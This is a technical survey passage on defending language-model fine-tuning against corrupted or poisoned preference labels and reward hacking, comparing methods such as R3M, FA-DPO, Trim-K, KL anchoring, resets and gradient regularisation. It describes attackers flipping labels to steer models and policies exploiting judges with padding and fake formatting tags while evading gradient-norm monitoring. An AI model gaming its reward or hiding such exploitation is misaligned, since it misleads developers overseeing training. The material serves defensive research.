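In three simulated robot tasks, Bukharin and colleagues compared R3M with standard training under random, short-sighted and "irrational" labels. The irrational labeller reverses the clearest comparisons, those with the largest difference in true reward. R3M had the higher average in every setting except the mildest irrational one, where 6.25% of labels were wrong. However, the two methods' ranges over ten runs partly overlapped.

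They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two public preference datasets without adding any errors. A commercial language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, compared the answers with those of the starting model:

| Method | Dialogue, win rate | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.2% | 59.95% |
| DPO after filtering out doubtful pairs | 53.33% | 63.20% |
| R3M with DPO | 63.5% | 62.29% |

Filtering requires training twice, first to find the doubtful pairs and then to learn from the rest. R3M gave a positive δ to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs, and Claude disagreed with the labels on those pairs more often than on others. This suggests many of those labels were wrong, although Claude and the reward model might share a preference that the human labellers didn't have.

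Errors that are rare in the whole dataset can still make up most of the labels on one subject. In the earlier example, an attacker reversed 100 of the 150 labels about a company. A reward model that learns about the company from those labels will mostly reproduce the attacker's labels, and R3M would then tend to treat the 50 honest labels as the outliers. Bias shared among labelers causes the same problem across the whole dataset.

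### Estimating which labels are flipped

Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip probability εᵢ for each comparison, from features such as the outputs' lengths. If p is the policy's predicted probability that the recorded winner is better, their method, FA-DPO, minimises

−log( (1 − εᵢ) · p + εᵢ · (1 − p) )

This is the ordinary loss on the recorded label, adjusted for the possibility that the label was flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues had rejected the version with a constant flip probability ε because its average differs from that of the clean loss. Xu and colleagues prove that the same model still minimizes both losses if the flip probabilities are correct.

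The practical difference between these methods lies in how strongly a label pushes the policy towards the recorded winner. The table gives this strength at a flip rate of 0.2, with λ = 0.3 for R3M:

| Policy's probability for the recorded winner | DPO | Conservative DPO | Corrected loss | R3M | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
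| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

When the policy strongly disagrees with a label, the corrected loss pushes the policy toward that label harder than ordinary DPO does, whereas FA-DPO almost ignores the label. Dr. DPO, another method designed for noisy labels, cannot ignore a label in this way. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that a flipped pair keeps some influence on a policy trained with Dr. DPO, however strongly the policy favours the output that the label rejects.

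Ignoring labels that contradict the policy is sensible only if the policy is mostly right. FA-DPO's guarantees have a similar weakness. The policy learns correctly if the flip probabilities are accurate, and the flip probabilities converge quickly if the policy's predictions are accurate, but neither result covers the case where both start out wrong. The software first fits the flip model using the early policy, before that policy has had time to memorise the wrong labels, and then alternates between updating the policy and the flip model. On one dataset with 20% flips, this initial phase raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

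Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on label flips that depended on the example. These results are for Pythia-1B, a small open model, on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Accuracy is the share of clean test comparisons that the policy's implicit scores rank correctly. For the last column, another language model compared the policy's answers with the supervised model's, and ties counted as half a win.

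| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.22% | 58.63% | 51.87% | 64.35% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.20% | 59.00% | 53.93% | 67.05% |
| Corrected loss | 70.13% | 61.70% | 47.67% | 57.80% |
| FA-DPO | 73.05% | 69.77% | 70.77% | 69.80% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the corrected loss did worse than no protection, although Chowdhury and colleagues had found it better than DPO when flips were random. It assumes a constant flip rate, which didn't hold here. FA-DPO's accuracy hardly fell, but its advantage in win rate was much smaller. DPO's win rate was even higher at 40% flips than at 20%, so these figures are a rough guide at best. With Llama 3.1 8B and 40% flips, FA-DPO had an accuracy of 78.87% against DPO's 64.96%, and a win rate of 68.50% against 56.10%.

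The test favoured FA-DPO because the researchers chose which labels to flip using a randomly initialised model of the same type as FA-DPO's own flip model. They adjusted it to produce the desired share of flips and reversed every label to which it assigned a flip probability of at least 0.8. They made the task harder by letting FA-DPO see only the length features, but the flips still followed a fixed rule, which is easier to learn than real human error. Without added flips, FA-DPO's accuracy was higher than DPO's, but its win rate was practically the same.

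### Limiting what an attacker can change

An attacker has no reason to flip labels by a rule that a flip model can learn. Yang and colleagues therefore assume only that the attacker has flipped at most K labels. They limit how much any K flips could change the training, without trying to identify which labels are false.

Their theory covers policies that score each output as a weighted sum of fixed features. For these policies, flipping a pair's label shifts the gradient by an amount proportional to the difference between the two outputs' features. The size of this shift is the same whichever output is labeled better, so an attacker can't hide it by flipping the label, and the team can compute it for every pair before training. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest possible shifts and runs DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight, down to 9% for the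 top pair in the main experiment.

Trimming also discards honest labels, often from the pairs whose responses differ most and so contribute most to training. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, and the attacker can flip 100 labels. The 100 largest gradient shifts from a flip average 1.5, and the next largest is 1.0. Without trimming, the attack can move the average gradient by at most 100 · 1.5 / 10,000, or 0.015. With trimming, the attack can contribute only about 0.010, but the paper's general bound allows up to another 0.025 for the loss of honest data. That bound is never lower than the worst case for ordinary DPO, so it doesn't prove that trimming helps. Yang and colleagues say their bounds don't rank the methods.

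The tests used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. Damage was measured as the KL divergence between a policy trained on clean data and one trained under attack. When the attack flipped the pairs with the largest shifts, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and Soft-Trim-K to 0.064. This attack is ideal for Trim-K because it concentrates on the pairs that Trim-K removes.

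Another attack flipped labels selected to steer the policy towards a particular target. Against this attack, the researchers also penalised moving away from the starting parameters. The divergence was 0.1296 with the penalty alone, and adding Trim-K lowered it only to 0.1176. In tests on three datasets, trimming and the penalty together beat DPO when the attacker controlled 20% to 30% of the labels. With smaller attacks, losing the trimmed data and applying the penalty could do more harm than the attack.

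The team also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the method throws away more uncorrupted data. The main experiments trained simple policies on fixed text features, with only preliminary tests of small nonlinear policies, so the results are weak evidence about full language models. Trim-K also doesn't cover attackers who add new pairs or rewrite the outputs.

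### What corruption-robust theory guarantees

Mandal and colleagues allow an attacker to change the outputs' features as well as the labels in a fraction ε of the dataset. Their method has three stages:

- It estimates the reward from the 1 − ε of comparisons that fit best. The software alternates between choosing those comparisons and refitting the reward to them. It first rescales and filters the features, because an attacker may have altered those too.
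- It collects all rewards close enough to the estimate to be plausible into what statisticians call a confidence set.
- It looks for the policy with the best result under the least favourable reward in that set.

Trim-K would discard a pair because a flip could do great harm, whereas this method discards a pair because its label fits badly.

How the guaranteed loss grows with ε depends on what the honest data cover. A dataset covers a direction in feature space if it contains enough comparisons between outputs that differ along that direction. If hardly any honest comparisons pair a formal answer with a casual one, a few false labels can determine what the model learns about formality. Uniform coverage requires the data to cover every direction, while the weaker conditions require, roughly, that the data cover the directions that matter for a good policy.

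| Setting | Coverage assumed | Growth of the bound with ε |
|---|---|---|
| One policy (Mandal and colleagues) | Uniform | Nearly proportional to ε |
| One policy | Bounded generalised coverage ratio | √ε |
| One policy | Low relative condition number | Fourth root of ε, when ε is small |
| Several agents (Nika and colleagues) | Uniform | Nearly proportional to ε |
| Several agents | A Nash equilibrium and every change by a single agent | √ε |

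Mandal and colleagues' bound is only nearly proportional to the corrupted share, ε. It grows with ε · e^√log(1/ε), so cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% makes the bound about 41 times smaller, whereas an exactly proportional bound would become 100 times smaller. A bound that grows with √ε would become 10 times smaller.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) covers several agents that affect one another, such as autonomous vehicles, each with its own preferences. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The bound limits the total the agents could still gain this way, and it grows with the number of agents. The methods that search for a Nash equilibrium take too much computation to be practical. By accepting a weaker kind of equilibrium, Nika and colleagues obtain a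 faster algorithm with the same √ε growth.

With any method, the worst-case error grows at least in proportion to ε. Suppose that people prefer output a 52% of the time in one world and 48% of the time in another. An attacker who can change 2% of the labels can make the recorded share 50% in both. The data are then the same in both worlds, so any learning method must do badly in at least one of them. If the attacker can change 4% of the labels, the two worlds can be twice as far apart. Nika and colleagues therefore describe the nearly linear rate as optimal under uniform coverage. For weaker coverage, they only match the √ε rate of earlier work and don't claim it is optimal.

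For feedback that arrives during training, Di, He and Gu had already shown that a loss proportional to the number of flips C is unavoidable. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, extend this kind of analysis to developers who care mainly about bad outcomes. Their measure, conditional value-at-risk, is the average reward over the worst fraction α of cases. Over T rounds, with d features, the regret is at most about

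(d / κ) · √(T / α) + d · C / (κ · α),

where κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns score differences into preference probabilities. If the developers look at the worst 5% of cases instead of the average, the first term grows about 4.5 times and the corruption term 20 times. A few false labels about rare, serious failures can therefore do far more harm than their number suggests.

Ni and Lai limit the influence of any single label by giving less weight to comparisons in directions where the learner has little data, since a label there would otherwise have the most influence. The learner sets each weight before the label arrives, so an adversary can't use that label to change it. In simulations of four attacks, weighting consistently reduced regret compared with the same method without weights.

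These guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but a language model learns its own features during training. The methods also need an upper limit on ε or C. If labellers share a bias that affects 40% of comparisons, ε is at least 0.4 and the bounds are too loose to be useful.

### Averaging reward models and planning for the worst

If a team can't repair the labels, it can still limit the damage when the policy learns from the reward model. Ramé and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2024 called weight averaged reward models (WARM). It trains several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different settings, and averages their parameters into one model. Because the models start from the same parameters and stay fairly similar, the averaged model's score is close to the average of their scores. Running it takes no more compute than running a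 single reward model. Unlike a smoothed backup, WARM doesn't act directly on the policy's parameters.

Averaging reward models reduces only the errors that differ between them. Suppose each of five models overrates an answer by 3 points because the labels were biased, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to about 0.45 but leaves the 3-point bias unchanged, however many models are trained on the same labels.

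Other methods keep the reward models separate and lower the reward when they disagree. This requires running all of them, and it misses errors they all share, because those cause no disagreement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) recounts Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that a policy still exploited an irrelevant feature when every model in the ensemble rewarded it.

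AdvPO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. Most reward models compute their score from an internal vector h as w · h plus a constant, where w contains the parameters of the last layer. AdvPO uses the reward model's training data to build a matrix M that records how well the data covered each direction of h. It then considers all values of w that remain plausible and trains the policy against a pessimistic one. If the policy's outputs change the average vector by g, the lowest plausible change in reward is

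w · g − b · √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g ),

where b sets how cautious the method is. Suppose M is 100 for a direction the data covered well and 1 for one they hardly covered, and b is 0.5. A move of one unit in the first direction costs 0.05, and in the second 0.5. If the reward model promises 0.4 for either move, only the first is still worthwhile.

AdvPO discourages the policy from exploring where the reward model has little data, which is where much reward hacking occurs. But a consistently biased dataset contains many examples of the bias. A reward model trained on Hahm and colleagues' alignment tampering data, for example, would have ample data on the keyword, so AdvPO would barely reduce the reward for using it. AdvPO also needs the reward model's training data, which a team using someone else's reward model may not have.

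### Discounting updates that a small error could reverse

Ono and colleagues focus on the sign of the advantage, which determines whether an update makes an output more or less probable. Their method, SignCert-PO, measures how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse that sign. If w changes by u, the advantage of output j changes by u · (hⱼ − h̄), where h̄ is the average vector of the outputs sampled for the same prompt. The smallest change that can bring the advantage Aⱼ to zero therefore has length

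Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

The update then multiplies each advantage by 1 − c / Δⱼ, where c is the size of the error the team wants to guard against. Suppose two outputs both have an advantage of 0.5, but their vectors lie 1 and 5 units from the average, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With c = 0.2, the first output gets a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of −1. Training therefore makes the second output less probable, even though its score was above average.

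Such reversals are common. The software chooses c so that a fixed share of the outputs in each batch (40% in one set of experiments) have a Δ below c, and it gives all of these outputs negative weights. The method thus assumes that a fragile positive score is more likely to be a reward model error than a real improvement.

To test this, Ono and colleagues trained small policies against proxy reward models that had learned from a stronger judge's labels. They then let the stronger judge compare the policies' outputs with reference answers written by people. The table gives the win rates for summaries of Reddit posts and, in the last column, for following general instructions:

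| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% |
| Three reward models with a penalty for disagreement | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% |
| BSPO, which changes the reward model's training | 40.4% | 78.3% | 63.1% | 31.3% |
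| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO did best in three of these four cases, but with the 3B model it was only slightly ahead of ordinary training. Its advantage was largest when the reward model was small or was trained on few comparisons. It added almost no computing time, whereas AdvPO made each step about 45% to 53% slower. During training on summaries with Pythia 1B, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own outputs fell towards 50% under ordinary training but stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO.

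For every method, the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest win rate according to the stronger judge. A developer has no access to the true reward and might choose worse settings. Some figures for competing methods also come from a single run. When the KL penalty was very weak, the stronger judge's score collapsed under SignCert-PO, as it did under ordinary training.

These experiments concern reward hacking and used no falsified labels, so they don't show how well the method works against an attacker. Its design gives little reason to expect protection once false labels have taught the reward model a clear preference, because Δ measures how strongly the reward model favours an output, whether or not that preference is right. If the labels consistently reward flattery, flattering answers can have large advantages that no small change in w would reverse, so SignCert-PO would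 leave their updates almost unchanged.

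## Limiting how far the model can move from a trusted version

Methods for learning from noisy labels fail when the labels consistently favour the wrong outputs. A team can still limit the damage, without knowing which feedback is wrong, by penalising changes that move the policy away from a version the team trusts. This is usually done with a KL penalty, as in several of the experiments above. The penalty doesn't correct the feedback, and it limits good changes as well as bad ones.

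### The penalty and the policy it favours

For a prompt s, the KL divergence of the policy π from its anchor π_ref is

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(a | s) · log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs a. It is zero when both models give every output the same probability. With the penalty, training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to control theory. If β is zero, the anchor has no effect, and the model can lose abilities it had before fine-tuning.

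Suppose the anchor answers politely 90% of the time and rudely 10% of the time, and faulty feedback gives rude answers a reward of 1 and polite ones 0. Moving to 50% rude answers raises the average reward by 0.4. The divergence is then 0.51, so at β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.26, which is less than the gain. Moving to 100% rude answers would raise the reward by 0.9 but incur a penalty of 1.15. The reward minus the penalty is highest at 45% rude answers.

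That figure comes from the formula for the best policy, which the earlier examples also used:

π\*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for the reward gives r(a) = β · log( π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) + β · log Z. Putting that into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

β · log Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the policy equals π\*, so no other policy does better.

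### The most that a false reward can do

Suppose all rewards lie within a range of width B. Z is the average of e^(r(a)/β) over the anchor's outputs, so it can't be smaller than the value of e^(r/β) for the lowest reward. It follows that

π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ≤ e^(B/β)

No output becomes more than e^(B/β) times as likely as it was under the anchor. With B = 1, the limit is about 7 times at β = 0.5 and about 5 × 10⁸ times at β = 0.05. Because the penalty strength β is in the exponent, dividing it by 10 raises the limit to the tenth power.

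The table shows the worst case for B = 1, in which every harmful output receives a reward of 1 and every other output receives 0.

| Share of harmful outputs under the anchor | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.1 | Best policy, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.9% | 99.6% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 7 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a trillion | 7 in a trillion | 22 in a billion | 0.05% |

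The limit depends only on the range of the rewards, so it holds even if an attacker controls every score within that range. A strong penalty keeps outputs rare if they are very rare under the anchor, but with a weak one, false rewards can turn a one-in-a-million output into the normal answer. Some developers use much weaker penalties still. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a coefficient of 0.001 for one training run, which would give a limit of e^1000, a number with 435 digits, for rewards with a range of 1. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards, but a penalty this weak guarantees practically nothing about individual outputs.

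The software also calculates the penalty only on training prompts, so the policy can change on other prompts without increasing the penalty. An attacker who runs the fine-tuning can remove the penalty by setting β to zero.

### Why the penalty slows sound learning

The limit applies equally to correctly rewarded outputs. If the anchor produces the right answer to a hard problem once in a million attempts, then at β = 0.5 the best policy produces it at most about 7 times in a million, even with perfect feedback. To let a good output's probability rise from 1% to 50%, developers need a β of about 0.22 or less, which also lets a falsely rewarded output rise by the same amount.

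Experiments show that keeping the model close to the trusted version can limit how much it improves. *ODIN* (2024) found that a larger penalty weight β kept answers from growing needlessly long, a common form of reward hacking, but left the policy close to the supervised model and lowered its score in comparisons. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, describes a test by the Skywork-OR1 project in which the penalty soon pushed the divergence towards zero and accuracy on a mathematics competition levelled off. The team therefore trained without the penalty. Several other projects in the survey also dropped it and got strong results, although two that kept it reported substantial improvements.

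These projects mostly train on mathematics and code, where a checker is often accurate. Without a penalty, the objective does not limit how far the policy can exploit the checker's remaining errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty proxy without correcting the proxy.

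*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the policy with the anchor only on outputs that a checker accepts, to avoid this drawback. The method ignores all other outputs and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The policy can then shift probability from rejected to accepted outputs without penalty, and is penalized only for changing the relative probabilities of accepted ones. This makes the safeguard depend on the checker. In the earlier example, where the answer key wrongly listed 112 for 17 × 6, the policy could move all its probability to answers of 112 without penalty.

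### Where the limit fails

If rewards have no fixed range, B is infinite and the limit disappears. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxy rewards with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential curve. It proves that a policy can reach any average proxy reward under these conditions with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the anchor. For example, suppose an output has a probability of one in a billion under the anchor and a false score of 10,000. A policy that produces it once in a thousand answers and otherwise copies the anchor has a divergence of only about 0.013, yet its average score is 10 points higher with no improvement in the other 999 answers.

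If the errors instead have light tails and are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, a weak enough penalty lets the true reward rise arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with an extreme score. The best sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, they doubt that a reward model's errors are independent of the true reward in practice.

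Developers can restore the limit by clipping the reward to between −c and c, so that B is at most 2c. *ODIN* reports that a well-chosen c improved results, but a very small c kept the policy from learning which outputs were best. DPO has no comparable protection, since its implicit scores can keep growing as long as the labels favour the same output.

The limit also describes the best policy, which training only approaches because the software can't go through every possible response (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The code may also fail to apply the intended penalty. *Probe with Participation Trophies* warns that differentiating the log-ratio on fixed sampled tokens doesn't generally give the gradient of the KL divergence. When the samples come from the current policy, that derivative averages zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average policy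 gradient. A penalty coded this way could appear in the training logs without keeping the policy close to the trusted version.

The anchor must also be trustworthy. If poisoned training produced it, the penalty helps preserve the damage. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raise a further problem, showing in theory that a KL constraint can't reliably control a sufficiently advanced agent if the anchor merely predicts what a trusted person would do. They consider today's systems too weak to fail in exactly this way, but a fine-tuning experiment gave some evidence that the problem is relevant in practice.

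### Moving the anchor

A fixed anchor can hinder long training runs. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term increasingly dominated the objective, so the policy changed less and less. The remedy was a reference reset, which replaces the anchor with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's stored statistics. The reset leaves the policy unchanged but lets it move further without being penalised for the distance it has already covered. In the *DeepSeek-R1* run with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the developers reset the anchor every 400 steps.

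Resets weaken the protection. Suppose training reaches the best policy before each reset. The next round starts from that policy and multiplies its probabilities by e^(r(a)/β) again. After i rounds, the probability of each output is proportional to

π_ref(a | s) · e^(i · r(a)/β)

Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is also the best policy for a single fixed anchor with a penalty of strength β/i. Ten rounds at β = 0.5 therefore produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.05. The limit on how many times more likely an output can become rises from about 7 to 5 × 10⁸, and falsely rewarded outputs that started at one in a million can make up 99.8% of answers. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) proves a similar limit for a different algorithm, where the bound on divergence from the supervised model grows in proportion to the number of updates.

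Errors also last longer, because each round builds on the rewards from all the earlier ones. With a fixed anchor, the best policy depends only on the current reward, so correcting the feedback also corrects that policy. Suppose a harmful answer and an honest one are equally likely at first. For two rounds at β = 0.5, the feedback gives the harmful answer 1 point and the honest one none, and then the developers correct the feedback.

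| Round | Feedback favours | Harmful per honest answer, fixed anchor | Harmful per honest answer, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful answer | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | Harmful answer | 7.4 | 55 |
| 3 | Honest answer | 0.14 | 7.4 |
| 4 | Honest answer | 0.14 | 1 |
| 5 | Honest answer | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the hypothetical run whose feedback went wrong after step 1,000, resetting the anchor every 400 steps would have moved it at step 1,200, before the alarm at step 1,400. The new anchor would include 200 bad updates. If the developers then fixed the judge and continued training, the penalty would make those updates harder to undo.

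A moving anchor can be combined with a fixed one. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train image generators with an anchor that gradually follows the model. They warn that one that follows too closely lets the model drift and can make reward hacking worse, so they also penalise moving away from the original pretrained model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) likewise penalises a language model's distance from both its initial and its current version, though mainly to let the model explore further.

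A short calculation shows what the fixed anchor contributes. Let β₁ be the strength of the penalty towards the fixed anchor and β₂ that towards the moving one, and let L be the logarithm of an output's probability relative to the fixed anchor. Apart from a constant that is the same for all outputs, each round changes L to

(β₂ · L + r(a)) / (β₁ + β₂)

Over repeated rounds, L settles at r(a) / β₁, however often the moving anchor resets. The moving anchor slows the policy down, but the fixed anchor determines how far it can eventually go, and that limit is again e^(B/β₁).

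### Resets that improved the results

By this reasoning, resets should achieve nothing that a weaker penalty couldn't. Ackermann and colleagues found that they sometimes do. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model in place of the true reward. This gold model compared the finished policies' summaries with ones written by people. In the runs with resets, the anchor moved every 200 steps. The table shows the policies' win rates:

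| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed anchor | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Pythia 1B gained almost 16 points and overtook the larger Pythia model trained with a fixed anchor, but Qwen2.5 1.5B gained nothing. On a second task, following general instructions, resets worked slightly better than a fixed anchor for the smallest Qwen model and worse for the other two.

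According to the calculation about the best policies, resets at β = 0.3 should match a fixed anchor at β = 0.06 after five rounds. Around the corresponding point in training, the two Pythia 1B runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score. Gradually lowering β while keeping the anchor fixed also helped, though less. The difference in gold score must therefore come from how training reaches a high proxy reward.

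Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to the flatness of the optimum. At a flat optimum, small changes to the parameters hardly lower the proxy reward, whereas at a sharp one they lower it a lot. The argument connects flatness with accuracy in three steps:

- Training that keeps the gradient small tends to end at flat optima.
- At a flat optimum, the policy's outputs are less likely to include pairs that are very similar but have very different proxy scores.
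- If the true reward changes only gradually between similar outputs, any such pair reveals an error in the proxy. Fewer of these pairs mean fewer errors of this kind.

The last step comes with a formula. Suppose the true rewards of similar outputs differ by at most D, but for a share P of the pairs that the policy produces, the outputs are similar and the proxy scores differ by more than K. If K is larger than D, the proxy's average Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

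2 · (σ(K) − σ(D))² · P

With K = 3, D = 1 and P = 10%, this is about 0.01. The formula gives a minimum, so avoiding such pairs removes one source of error but doesn't make the proxy accurate.

The proof assumes that outputs are points in a continuous space, that the policy's outputs are normally distributed around a mean, and that the proxy score changes smoothly. But language models produce discrete tokens, and it is hard to say how far apart two texts are. The assumption that the true reward changes gradually is also doubtful, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, because changing a single digit can make a correct mathematical answer wrong.

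The experiments give the argument some support. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) jumped after each reset and fell again once the reward had levelled off. The sharpness of the optimum and the proxy's loss on the policy's current outputs fell with it. This would explain why resets worked better with more steps between them.

### Penalising the gradient

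Resets control the gradient only indirectly and need many training steps. Gradient regularisation, the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose instead, subtracts a cost from the objective:

average proxy reward − γ · (gradient norm)²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the software computes the gradient, shifts most of the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same outputs. The difference between the two gradients gives the direction in which the gradient norm grows. In one setup this lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little because generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds. The method does not anchor the policy to a trusted version, so the policy can move as far as the proxy reward leads it.

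The clearest test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a program checked the answers. In the other, a small language model judged them, with the correct answer in front of it. The figures are the shares of test problems that the policies solved:

| Method | 0.5B policy, program | 1.5B policy, program | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
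| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The 1.5B policy lost nearly all its ability when it was trained on the judge's feedback without regularisation. The KL penalty prevented this collapse, and gradient regularisation worked even better. When the program provided the feedback, the 0.5B policy scored about 8 points lower with the KL penalty than without it, because the penalty slowed useful learning.

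Gradient regularisation's lead over the KL penalty may be partly due to the settings. The researchers didn't tune β for these problems, and they used a higher learning rate for gradient regularisation. The results for the 1.5B policies also appear to come from single runs. On general instructions, where they tuned both methods, gradient regularisation raised the win rate of a 3B model to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty and 49.2% for resets. It did best with weaker reward models, but resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

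In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) limit changes in a different internal quantity, which they call energy loss. It is the difference between the sums of the absolute values in the vectors entering and leaving the policy's last layer. Energy loss rose during reinforcement learning, most sharply in outputs that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking. Penalising changes from the supervised model's energy loss gave better results than a KL penalty. With Llama 3 8B on general instructions, GPT-4 preferred answers from the model trained with the energy-loss penalty in 51% of comparisons and answers from the model trained with the KL penalty in 20%.

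### The gradient norm as a warning sign

The gradient norm is available at every step, so a team can also monitor it without changing the training. In an unregularised training run on GSM8K by Ackermann and colleagues, the norm began to rise when the policy started to exploit the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags. These additions raised the judge's score while true accuracy fell.

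The norm can also rise for harmless reasons, as it did after every reset, and it can fall when something is wrong. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) found that the gradient norm for a single answer tends to shrink with the square root of the answer's length, even when its quality doesn't improve. An answer four times as long would have about half the norm, so a policy that learns to pad its answers could hide part of the rise. The norm can also be low when reward hacking has completely succeeded, because the policy gradient vanishes once every output gets the same false score.

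Ackermann and colleagues warn that an optimum can be flat and still wrong. In that case, gradient regularisation could even cause reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be misleading. They didn't observe this in their experiments, but they tested only rewards that were inaccurate on their own, without anyone falsifying labels or changing the reward during a run. An attacker could create a flat optimum. For example, if false labels teach the reward model to give the same bonus to every answer that recommends a certain product, small changes to the policy's parameters won't remove the bonus, and the gradient norm may not reveal the attack.

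## Smoothed backup copies of the parameters

A KL penalty can slow the damage from corrupted feedback, but it doesn't give the team an earlier model to restore. Checkpoints provide one if the team saved a copy before the corruption began and can identify it. A smoothed backup is a single extra copy of the parameters that lags behind the policy, so it lacks part of any recent change, good or bad. The team can restore it without knowing when the feedback went wrong, but the backup also absorbs the corruption after a while, at a rate that depends on a setting chosen in advance.

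### How the average works

The most common smoothed backup is an exponential moving average (EMA). It starts as a copy of the initial model. After each training step, the software updates every parameter in it by the rule

backup ← η · backup + (1 − η) · current

The decay rate η is slightly below 1. At η = 0.995, each update keeps 99.5% of the backup and mixes in 0.5% of the current policy. If one of the policy's parameters jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the backup's value for it is 0.005 after one step, 0.5 after about 138 steps and 0.63 after 200.

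Repeating the rule makes the backup a weighted average of all versions of the policy so far. The version from k steps ago has weight (1 − η) · η^k, so older versions count for less. The memory of the average is the weighted average age of these versions, which is about 1/(1 − η) steps, or 100 steps at η = 0.99, 200 at 0.995 and 1,000 at 0.999.

Updating the backup less often lengthens its memory. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, updated theirs every 16 steps. With a decay rate of η = 0.998, this gives a memory of about 8,000 training steps, compared with 500 when the backup is updated at every step. To work out the backup's memory, a team therefore needs to know both the decay rate and how often the software applies it.

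Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't necessarily produce a working network. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) cites research on networks trained from the same starting point, which often remain similar enough to average. Successive versions of one policy also share a starting point.

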